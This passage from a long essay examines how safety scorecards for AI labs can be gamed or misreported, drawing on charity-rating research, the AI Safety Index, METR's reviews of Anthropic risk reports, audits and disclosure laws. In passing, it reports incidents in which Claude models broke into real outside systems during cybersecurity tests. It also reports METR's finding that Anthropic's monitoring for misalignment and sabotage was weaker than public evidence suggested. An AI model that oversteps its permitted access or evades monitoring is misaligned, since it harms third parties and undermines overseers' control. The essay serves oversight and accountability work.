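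The bunching appeared in charities' financial scores but not in their accountability scores. Many charities stayed at 89 for accountability, although they could have gained points by adopting policies that Charity Navigator recommended. They may have found it easier to change their finances, or how they reported them, than their governance.

Mayo found two signs that some of the response was misreporting. One was the ratio of wages to program expenses, which falls when a charity relabels office costs as program costs. For about 19% of rated charities, this ratio was well below what Mayo expected from similar unrated charities. Fewer than 16% should have been that low by chance, so the difference is modest, and the comparison assumes that unrated charities reported honestly.

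The other, more direct sign was that charities whose reported totals didn't match the sum of their own figures bunched strongly just above 90. When Mayo recalculated their scores with the correct totals, the bunching moved to just below 90, and some four-star charities dropped to three stars. Honest mistakes would have lowered scores about as often as they raised them. But these errors accounted for only about 2% of the bunching, so most of it must have come from real changes or from misreporting that is harder to detect.

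### What a fourth star was worth

Charities had a financial reason to want another star. When Charity Navigator revised its formula in June 2016, 19% of charities gained a star and 8% lost one, although nothing about the charities had changed. Mayo compared three-star charities that gained a fourth star with those that stayed at three, and found that the new star raised donations by about 6%. Donors responded to the change in the formula as if the charities had improved. Charities that lost a star saw no significant fall in donations, perhaps because existing supporters didn't check the rating again.

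It is less clear how the gain varies with a charity's size. In the draft, small charities gained the most from a fourth star, at 11%, but in The Conversation's *Charities can get a 6% donations boost*, Mayo wrote that larger charities gained more than average.

*Charity Ratings* (Yörük, 2016), an earlier study with a simpler approach, compared charities just above a rating cut-off with those just below. It found that an extra star generally had a minor effect on donations, though the effect was about 20% for small charities. Such a comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If the charities that manage to get over the cut-off also have better fundraisers, they would raise more money anyway, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the star. Studies that measure a scorecard's effects by comparing labs on either side of a cut-off will have the same problem.

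### Stars or a continuous score

Mayo compares how star ratings and scores out of 100 affect charities' incentives to improve. With stars, a charity at 89 has a strong incentive to gain a point, while one at 82 has almost none, because another point would still leave it with three stars. If donors saw only the score out of 100, every charity would have a small incentive to improve. Stars therefore produce larger changes at fewer charities. Charities near a cutoff between ratings are also the most tempted to misreport.

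Stars could also lead the best charities to make less effort, since a score of 98 earned no more stars than a score of 90. Mayo found little sign of this. Average scores at charities that nearly always had four stars drifted down from a peak of 97 to about 94, then seemed to recover.

Mayo doesn't say which system is better, because that depends on how much large changes at a few charities are worth compared with small changes at many, and on how much donors benefit from a simple rating. The case for stars or letters is weaker for labs, because a scorecard that covers nine companies should motivate more than the one or two near a cut-off.

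Labs would also find it harder to aim for a cut-off, because a lab such as OpenAI can't calculate what seven reviewers will think of its governance. Charities could calculate their own scores from Charity Navigator's published formula and see what they needed for another star. So labs may not bunch just above the cut-offs as charities did, and nine companies are too few to measure whether they do.

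### A grade lost by three hundredths of a point

A cut-off can mislead readers even if no lab tries to reach it. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, OpenAI scored 2.10 (C) in Summer 2025, 2.31 (C+) in Winter 2025 and 2.28 (C) in Summer 2026, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade. The Summer 2026 grade comes from the summary table. A stray C+ appears in that edition's results text, and its web page carried no correction in July 2026.

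The difference of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's safety practices got worse. Between the editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on incidents and military use, any of which could have changed the score. Reviewers' judgement alone could also explain the difference. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave OpenAI a B- instead of a C, OpenAI's total would rise by 0.03, enough for a C+.

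Letter grades can also hide larger differences. Axios reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, without mentioning that OpenAI's score was 0.27 higher. That gap is nine times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C. At the bottom of the Winter 2025 table, a difference of 0.04 separated DeepSeek's D (1.02) from Alibaba Cloud's D- (0.98).

The institute could avoid most of this by publishing the total as a number, with a range showing how much reviewers disagreed. If it wants to keep the letters, it could change a company's letter only when the score has moved by more than reviewers usually disagree.

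### The cheapest-gain test

Before publishing a scorecard, a rating body can work out the easiest way for a lab to raise its score on each indicator, then ask whether doing so would reduce risk. Suppose a fictional lab, Calder, is graded on five equally weighted indicators, each scored out of 100.

| Indicator | Score now | Cheapest way to raise it | Cost | New score | Does risk fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
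| Whistleblowing policy | 20 | Have lawyers write a better policy | $30,000 | 80 | Not unless managers follow it |
| Outside testing | 40 | Hire a friendly tester for a few days | $200,000 | 70 | Hardly |
| Refusals on a public benchmark | 70 | Train the model on similar questions | $50,000 | 95 | Hardly |
| Number of recorded incidents (fewer is better) | 50 | Tell staff to record only serious ones | Nothing | 80 | No, it probably rises |
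| Cost of defeating safeguards | 30 | Block more known methods of attack | $3 million | 60 | Yes |

Calder's total is 42. The first four changes could raise it to 71 for $280,000 without making Calder any safer. Improving its safeguards would cost $3 million and add only six points, so a manager whose job is to improve the grade would do that last.

The rating body can now repair the indicators. It could give credit for a whistleblowing policy only with evidence of how the lab handled past reports, and for outside testing only if the testers had enough time and could publish what they found. It could keep the benchmark's questions secret. The incident indicator does the most damage because it rewards a lab for not looking for incidents, so the rating body could replace it with one that scores how well the lab investigates incidents and fixes their causes.

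The rating body then has to repeat the test, because each repaired indicator has its own easiest route to a higher score. If the benchmark's questions are secret, for example, Calder might train its model to refuse anything that looks slightly suspicious, so the rating body would also need to ask the model harmless questions.

A gate would also help. If no lab could score more than 50 overall until its safeguards scored at least 60, the four cheap changes would raise Calder's total only from 42 to 50. Once Calder had spent the $3 million, its total would be 77.

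The costs in such a table are guesses, and a rating body may not know the cheapest ways for a lab to game its grade. Former lab employees probably do, so the rating body could pay a few of them to play the part of the lab.

The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can improve its score "with relatively modest effort", which is a good starting point for the test. An easy gain in score is a problem only when it doesn't reduce risk. In Winter 2025, the institute suggested that DeepSeek complete the survey and consider signing the EU's code of practice. Completing the survey would cost little money and wouldn't make DeepSeek's models any safer, though the answers might help outsiders find problems. In Summer 2026, it advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. That would also cost little money, but it could stop a dangerous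 release.

### Checking whether the ranking holds

The cheapest-gain test examines how labs might respond to a scorecard, while sensitivity analysis tests whether the results depend on choices the rating body could reasonably have made differently. The OECD handbook suggests leaving out indicators one at a time, allowing for errors in the data, and trying other ways to fill in missing data, put results on a common scale, set weights and combine scores. The rating body recalculates the results each time and publishes the range of ranks that each country, or lab, could have had. It can also work out which choice affects the ranks most.

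Outsiders can use the published domain grades to check roughly how much the AI Safety Index's ranking depends on its weights. The order of the top three hardly depends on them, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. Only differences too small to change a letter grade could reverse the order, such as OpenAI's slight lead over Anthropic in risk assessment.

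Meta's fourth place is also fairly secure. Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta only in current harms. If the other domains were weighted equally, current harms would have to count for about 40% of the total for Alibaba Cloud to overtake Meta.

Fifth place is much less certain. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, yet Alibaba Cloud's letter grades were as good as Z.ai's in five domains and better in governance. Z.ai's lead must come from differences too small to show in the letter grades. Listing the two as tied would be more accurate.

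This check covers the weights, but not the evidence or the reviewers. If the institute published reviewers' grades without their names, anyone could see how the ranking changed when one reviewer was left out. A stable ranking still wouldn't show that the index measures safety, because five indicators that all reward good paperwork would rank labs very consistently. The handbook warns that no such analysis can make up for a poor account of what the index is supposed to measure.

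### Whether to publish a total

The handbook quotes a description of two camps, the aggregators and the non-aggregators. Aggregators think a single figure can capture something real and will attract the media and, through them, policymakers. Non-aggregators would publish the indicators without combining them, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary.

The exchange in May 2025 about AI Lab Watch's many numbers was a version of this argument. The reader who questioned them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, worked at Anthropic, one of the companies on the scorecard. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers partly by saying there was no obvious way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

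Another commenter, habryka, who had helped design the site, argued that readers could use the numbers to decide where to look, rather than face a huge amount of prose without guidance. In the planning category, for example, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, and the other five companies 1% or 0%. A reader can see at once which two companies' plans are worth reading about.

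This is a good defence of scores for each category, but it doesn't justify adding them up. A reader who saw only a total of 20% wouldn't know where to look. Totals are also harder to interpret. The AI Safety Index defines a C for safety frameworks, but an overall C could come from six Cs or from three As and three Fs. A lab with three Fs probably has dangerous gaps that a lab with six Cs doesn't.

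The best argument for an overall grade is that people will read it. The Future of Life Institute wants to put pressure on companies' reputations, and few people will study 54 domain grades. Axios put the top three companies' overall grades near the start of its article. If the institute stopped publishing an overall grade, journalists might well calculate their own, probably by taking a simple average without gates or sensitivity analysis.

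A rating body can keep much of that benefit by making the domain grades the most prominent part of the scorecard and showing the total below them as a number with a range. The scorecard would get fewer headlines, because "2.1 to 2.5" is harder to report than "C", and this would hurt a scorecard that relies on publicity. But the lost headlines would include those about a company whose grade fell because its score changed by only 0.03.

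## Finding and deterring misreporting

A rating body can publish a wrong grade even if it chooses good measures and combines them sensibly, because most of what it knows about a lab comes from the lab. Charities also supplied the figures for their own ratings, and Mayo found that some of those just above the four-star cut-off had reported totals that didn't match the sum of their own numbers. Other researchers have found more ways to spot misreporting by charities. Few outsiders have had enough access to a lab's internal information to try similar checks.

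### Lying, reclassification, selective disclosure and silence

A lab lies when it states something it knows to be false. It reclassifies when it moves unchanged work into a category that scores better. It discloses selectively when it publishes true statements but leaves out facts that would change a reader's conclusion. A lab can also leave a question unanswered.

| Kind | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
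| Lying | A lab says outsiders tested a model before its release, when they tested it afterwards | Hypothetical |
| Reclassification | A lab counts $50 million of ordinary tuning as safety research | Hypothetical |
| Selective disclosure | Anthropic gives the public a less worrying account of how much AI speeds up its research than it gives an outside evaluator | Documented |
| Silence | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI don't answer the AI Safety Index's survey | Documented |

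METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version describes the speed-up in the company's research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

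This is a mild case, because the public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, and Anthropic gave METR the fuller version. But people who read only the public statement couldn't have known how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

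There seems to be no public case of a lab knowingly lying to a rating body. A disputed letter to Congress shows how hard it would be to prove one. The letter was about incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says Anthropic wrote that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. This does not show that whoever wrote the letter knew it was wrong.

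The same incidents led to an honest error that would have looked like concealment from outside. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of them after searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, while they were gathering material to share with METR for an outside review, and then found a fourth incident. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A scorecard that counted Anthropic's incidents in early August would have been wrong, though nobody had lied. A rating body should therefore let a lab correct its own errors without losing points, or labs will have a reason not to look for them.

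### How researchers detected misreporting by charities

A manager who has understated a charity's overhead is unlikely to admit it in a survey. To avoid this problem, Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa (2024), in another paper called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, used a list experiment, which lets people admit something without the researcher learning who did.

Suppose researchers randomly divide managers into two groups. They ask the first group to add up two harmless numbers, such as the size of the charity's board and the manager's years of service, and to report only the total. The second group adds a third number, the percentage points by which the charity lowers its reported overhead. If the totals average 18 in the first group and 28 in the second, charities lower their reported overhead by about 10 points on average, but researchers can't tell from a total what any one manager did. A double-list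 experiment uses two lists of harmless numbers and adds the sensitive question to a different list for each group. Every manager then contributes to the estimate, and researchers can compare the results from the two lists.

Kim and colleagues estimated that managers may understate overhead ratios by about 10 percentage points, with a range from 7 to 16. At 10 points, a charity with real overhead of 25% would report 15%. Gregory and Howard found a gap of roughly that size at the four youth charities they studied. But the estimate is an average, so it could reflect many charities slightly understating their overhead or a few greatly understating it. It also relies on managers trusting the method enough to answer honestly.

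Other researchers looked for figures that an honest charity would rarely report. A charity that relies on donations almost always spends money to raise them, so fundraising costs of zero are suspicious. Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006) examined charities that reported no such costs. According to *Identical ratios* (Ling and Roberts, 2024), the study found that charities were more likely to report zero, or too little, when executives' pay was more sensitive to the program ratio. Zeros are easy to spot, but a charity that wants to hide its fundraising costs can easily report a small figure instead.

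Ling and Roberts proposed a less obvious warning sign, a program ratio that stays the same while total spending changes a lot. Suppose a charity spends $8 million on programs and $2 million on overhead, so its program ratio is 80%. The next year it hires $500,000 worth of finance staff and changes nothing else. Its ratio should fall to 76.2%. To report 80% again, it would have to charge $400,000 of overhead to programs.

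The study covered 4,063 fairly large US nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, using only years in which total spending had changed by at least 5%. In 23% of cases the ratio was identical, meaning it had changed by less than 0.5%. Identical ratios were more common where the charity had more to gain from them: when donors had responded to the ratio in the past, when executives' pay had moved with it, and when the charity received government grants.

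Some charities may have been hiding improvements. A charity negotiates with the federal government how much of a grant it can spend on administration, and if it reports lower overhead this year, officials may allow it less next time. Its manager would therefore prefer a steady overhead ratio.

Ling and Roberts also worked out where charities probably made the adjustments. Most charities with identical ratios changed how they split several kinds of cost between programs and overhead, usually wages, benefits, office expenses and travel. Those that adjusted only one line mostly used "other expenses", where an outsider can hardly judge what is reasonable. They seldom touched accounting and legal fees, because the tax form's instructions put most of these under administration. Misreporting was therefore concentrated in the most loosely defined categories, which is a bad sign for safety spending,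 since labs have no agreed definition of it.

A ratio that is identical every year gives a rating body a reason to ask how it was calculated, but doesn't prove misreporting by itself. A charity might apply the same percentages every year out of habit, and a few honest ratios will stay the same by chance. A rating body should also question a lab that reported the same safety share for three years while its research budget tripled.

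### Whether oversight reduces it

Krishnan and Yetman (2011) found that regulatory oversight reduced the shifting of costs from administration to programs at nonprofit hospitals. According to Ling and Roberts, Yetman and Yetman (2012) found that stronger regulation also made charities less likely to report fundraising costs that were zero or too low.

But Ling and Roberts found that identical ratios were more common in states with more laws on charities' governance and disclosure. They suggest that regulators already knew to look for missing fundraising costs but not yet for identical ratios, so charities in strict states used the method nobody was checking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because states differ in other ways too. If it is right, a rating body that publishes its full list of checks will mostly teach labs which figures to adjust to pass them.

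Who bears the penalty also matters. *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance*, from UT Austin News, describes an online experiment by Eric Chan and Xinyu Zhang in which participants played nonprofit managers who could inflate their program ratios to attract donors. Managers who had accepted lower pay for the sake of the mission were much more likely to inflate the ratio than equally committed managers on higher pay. Chan thinks they felt entitled to do so because of their sacrifice. Penalising the organisation deterred misreporting better than penalising the manager at low-paying nonprofits, while the reverse was true at high-paying ones.

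Frontier labs pay very well, so the experiment is weak evidence for making a named executive answerable for what a lab reports. But some people at labs believe the world is safer if their company stays ahead, and an employee with that belief could justify a misleading answer much as the low-paid managers did.

### What silence should score

The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' official statements as true when it compiles the AI Safety Index, and it calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. The institute often can't tell whether a lab has poor safety practices or has good ones but says little about them. It surveyed the companies to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine answered.

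Answering also counts as an indicator, worth 1.7% of a lab's total if reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally. A lab with good answers loses more than that by not answering, because it also gives up credit on other indicators, but bad answers might lower a lab's score more than not answering would.

Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, for scoring silence harshly. Suppose that five labs deserve scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on some question, and that the rating body gives the average, 50, to any lab that doesn't answer. The top two labs answer. The other three deserve 30 on average, so the rating body lowers the score for silence to 30, and the lab that deserves 50 answers too. The remaining two deserve 20 on average, so the rating body lowers the score for silence to 20, and the lab that deserves 30 answers, leaving only the worst lab silent.

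The argument assumes that the rating body can check the answers. If it can't, the lab that deserves 10 can claim to deserve 90. A low score for silence makes labs disclose more when someone can check their claims, but it gives them a reason to lie when nobody can.

The score for silence should depend on whether the rating body can check the answer. If it can, for instance by asking an outside tester to confirm when they got access to a model, silence should score lower than the worst honest answer. A lab that admits nobody outside tested its model might get 10 points out of 100, and a lab that doesn't answer would get zero. If the rating body can't check, it could print "no answer" without taking points off, and give only small credit to the labs that did reply. Labs also have good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as how they guard their model weights. They could show the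 evidence to an outside evaluator, who would confirm to the rating body only that it exists and seems adequate.

### What METR saw that the public didn't

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, each time with access to nonpublic material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic's next report, in February 2026, argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. METR said it expected Anthropic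 to revise the public report accordingly.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

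Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers have to rely on public documents and survey answers to score how well companies monitor and control models used internally. If public evidence makes monitoring look better than it is at Anthropic, which publishes more than most labs, it may do the same for other labs, but nobody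 can tell by how much without similar access.

The review also shows why a scorecard needs more detail than "an outside evaluator agreed". A lab could accurately quote METR's agreement that the risk was low, while a critic could accurately quote METR's judgement of the report. A rating body should record separately whether the evaluator accepted the conclusion and whether it thought the lab's evidence justified it.

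On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team much closer, employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and works on company hardware in company offices. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

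A lab can still redact evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal metrics and interviews with researchers to judge how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, most of the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Outsiders can't check how the team weighed the evidence behind that estimate, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

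### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean three weeks of testing or several years inside the company. A scorecard that gives both the same credit will encourage labs to choose the shorter one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Main access | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
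|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to a model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; compute records; past incidents; interviews with staff | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
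| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and compare the company's policies with its documents, but they still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At the third level, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them. The fourth level is designed to catch a company that is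 trying to deceive its auditors.

METR's autumn assessment doesn't fit neatly into one level. It had the duration, internal records and interviews of the second level, but METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. The October review of the misalignment section involved no testing, so it wouldn't reach even the first level, though METR saw documents that an ordinary tester wouldn't.

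Even a careful audit can mislead if it covers the wrong thing. An auditor might find that a lab protects its public service well and conclude that its security is good, even though the computers that store its model weights are poorly guarded. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

Audits are also subject to Goodhart's law. If labs know what auditors will look for, they can prepare for that and neglect the rest. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and want auditors to choose their own measures, protect their criteria against gaming and change the scope of an audit when something looks wrong. They also want procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever possible, but this can make the criteria easier to game. An auditor could publish the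 general method and keep the test questions and the choice of records secret until after the audit.

### What the law requires labs to report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release, and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

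SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, about how it manages that risk, and about whether it follows its own framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The ban arguably covers what a lab tells a rating body in a survey, because it isn't limited to official filings. It wouldn't cover a false answer about something like watermarking, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

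New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty for failing to report or for making false statements is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, keep technical documentation, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, and "incomplete"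 covers some cases of selective disclosure.

For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. The American fines are too small to deter a large lab by themselves, though an official finding that it had lied could drive away customers and staff. Despite the larger fines, the European rules are of limited use to a rating body, because most of what labs send to the AI Office stays confidential.

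### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Deep audits take a lot of skilled work. If six evaluators spent eleven weeks on each of the AI Safety Index's nine companies, the audits would take 594 person-weeks, or more than eleven years of one person's time. No scorecard team could do that twice a year, and few people have the expertise.

Labs can also have good reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. If that is true, publishing the evidence could increase risk. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring labs to describe and justify what they redact from the documents it covers, and to keep the full text for five years. An evaluator can also say, as METR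 did, whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. An evaluator whose reputation depends on access to a lab might also soften a report to keep that access, even if the lab doesn't pay it.

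*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Labs could pay into a similar fund and let someone else pick the auditor. Those audits would be harder to check, though, because most judgements about a lab's safety don't have a right answer that a second visit can confirm, as pollution readings do.

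Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs make no structured, standard, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. An auditor can therefore confirm that a lab ran its tests honestly without learning whether the tests measure the risk. This limits what audits can add on the largest risks, but scorecards also grade many simpler matters of fact, such as whether a lab gave testers access before a release and for how long.

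### Checks for a rating body with little money

A small rating body should start with checks that take a few hours per lab and reserve more demanding checks for claims that could change a grade.

1. Check the arithmetic, and compare each figure with the one in the last edition. Ask about any share that hasn't moved while the lab has grown a lot.
2. Compare the lab's answers with its other public documents, as a Columbia University mathematician did with the figures Columbia had sent to U.S. News. Give most weight to documents in which a false statement is illegal. Anthropic has filed for a share offering, Mowshowitz notes, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks lawsuits from them.
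3. Write to every outside tester the lab names. Ask when it had access, to which version of the model, for how long, who paid, and whether the lab could block or edit its findings.
4. Replace general questions with narrow ones, and have a named executive sign the answers. "Do you test for dangerous capabilities?" invites a yes. "On what date did the last outside test of this model finish?" is much harder to answer misleadingly.
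5. Give current and former employees a safe way to correct the record, and hire a lawyer to help design it. A staff member who contacts a rating body may not have the legal protection that SB 53 gives to those who report to the authorities.
6. Pick a few claims at random and ask for the underlying records, preferably ones the lab keeps for another purpose, such as the payroll data that US regulators now use for nursing home staffing. If a lab makes 20 claims and five are false, checking three at random has a 60% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 15%.
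7. Pay for an outside audit only when a lab's grade depends on a claim that the cheaper checks can't settle. If the lab refuses to allow it, give no credit for the claim, and publish the refusal.

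## Judging whether scorecards have changed what labs do

A scorecard can lead labs to improve their safety work or to game the grading only if they care about their grades. Charities had good reason to care about their star ratings, since a fourth star raised donations by about 6%. Nobody has measured how much a better safety grade helps a lab win customers, recruits or goodwill from regulators.

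Max Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that his institute's index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the labs. He gave no example of a decision that had changed, and as head of the institute he is not a neutral source. When the previous edition came out, he blamed the labs' poor results on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025), so he may not expect grades to achieve much without laws.

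### What evidence of influence would look like

Changes soon after a scorecard is published are the easiest sign to look for, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the scorecard caused them. The AI Safety Index comes out about every six months, and in that time labs also face new laws, competitors and bad press. Comparing scored practices with unscored ones helps, as does comparing grades with independent tests.

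| What to check | If grades improve safety | If labs work only on their grades | If grades have no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Changes follow criticism in an edition | Changes follow criticism in an edition | Changes follow other events |
| Scored and unscored practices | Scored practices improve and unscored ones don't suffer | Scored practices improve while unscored ones stagnate or get worse | Both kinds change at about the same rate |
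| Grades and independent tests | Both improve | Grades improve but test results don't | Neither responds to publication |

Suppose a scorecard counts whether labs let outside testers publish their findings, but not whether they hold emergency drills. At first, three of ten labs follow each practice. A year later, six let testers publish and five hold drills. If both practices would otherwise have spread equally fast, the scorecard may account for only one of the three labs that began letting testers publish, since two labs began holding drills without being scored on it.

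FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to defeat a model's safeguards would be a good independent test, but they began only in July 2026. For now, the best clues are in labs' documents, where labs sometimes copy a definition or format from whoever they were trying to satisfy.

### Scores over four editions

The Future of Life Institute published its first set of scores in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and its third set in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Z.ai appears as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

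| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
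| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Substantial survey answers | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The average score rose most between the first two editions, when the institute also changed its method most. It dropped indicators such as carbon offsets and data crawling, and cut the survey from 85 questions to 34.

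OpenAI's score rose the most, by 0.78, and about half of the gain came from the transparency domain, where its grade went from D- to B. OpenAI had declined to support the first edition, and the Future of Life Institute took one grade step off companies that didn't engage with the survey. For the second edition, OpenAI answered the survey and the institute replaced most of the domain's indicators. Much of the gain may therefore reflect OpenAI's cooperation with the institute, or the new indicators, rather than how OpenAI handled risk.

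Moving a single indicator may also have changed grades. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. Google DeepMind, which the institute criticised for lobbying against state AI laws, rose from D to C- in governance and fell from B to C in information sharing. Anthropic, which had been more supportive of such laws, fell from A- to B- in governance and kept its A- in information sharing. One would expect these changes even if neither company had done anything differently.

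DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in half a year and then fell by more than half. Its safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much. The Winter 2025 edition gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation, which may have made them more generous, but they had similar background in Summer 2026, when the score fell. Swings of half a point seem possible for the lowest-scoring labs, where reviewers have little evidence to grade.

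xAI's fall of 0.52 came mostly from governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D). Those are the domains where a missing survey should hurt most, since nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing. The scandal over users making Grok, xAI's model, undress people in photographs can't explain much of the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms.

Anthropic's score has stayed within 0.03 since Summer 2025. Its practices may hardly have changed, or some may have improved while others got worse. Reviewers may also have come to expect more as models became more dangerous, although their instructions define each grade in absolute terms. The institute could check whether reviewers' standards have risen by having the current panel regrade the evidence from an old edition without being told its date. It could also publish separate averages for David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha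 Revanur and Stuart Russell, who have served on all four panels.

### The Transparency Index's rise and fall

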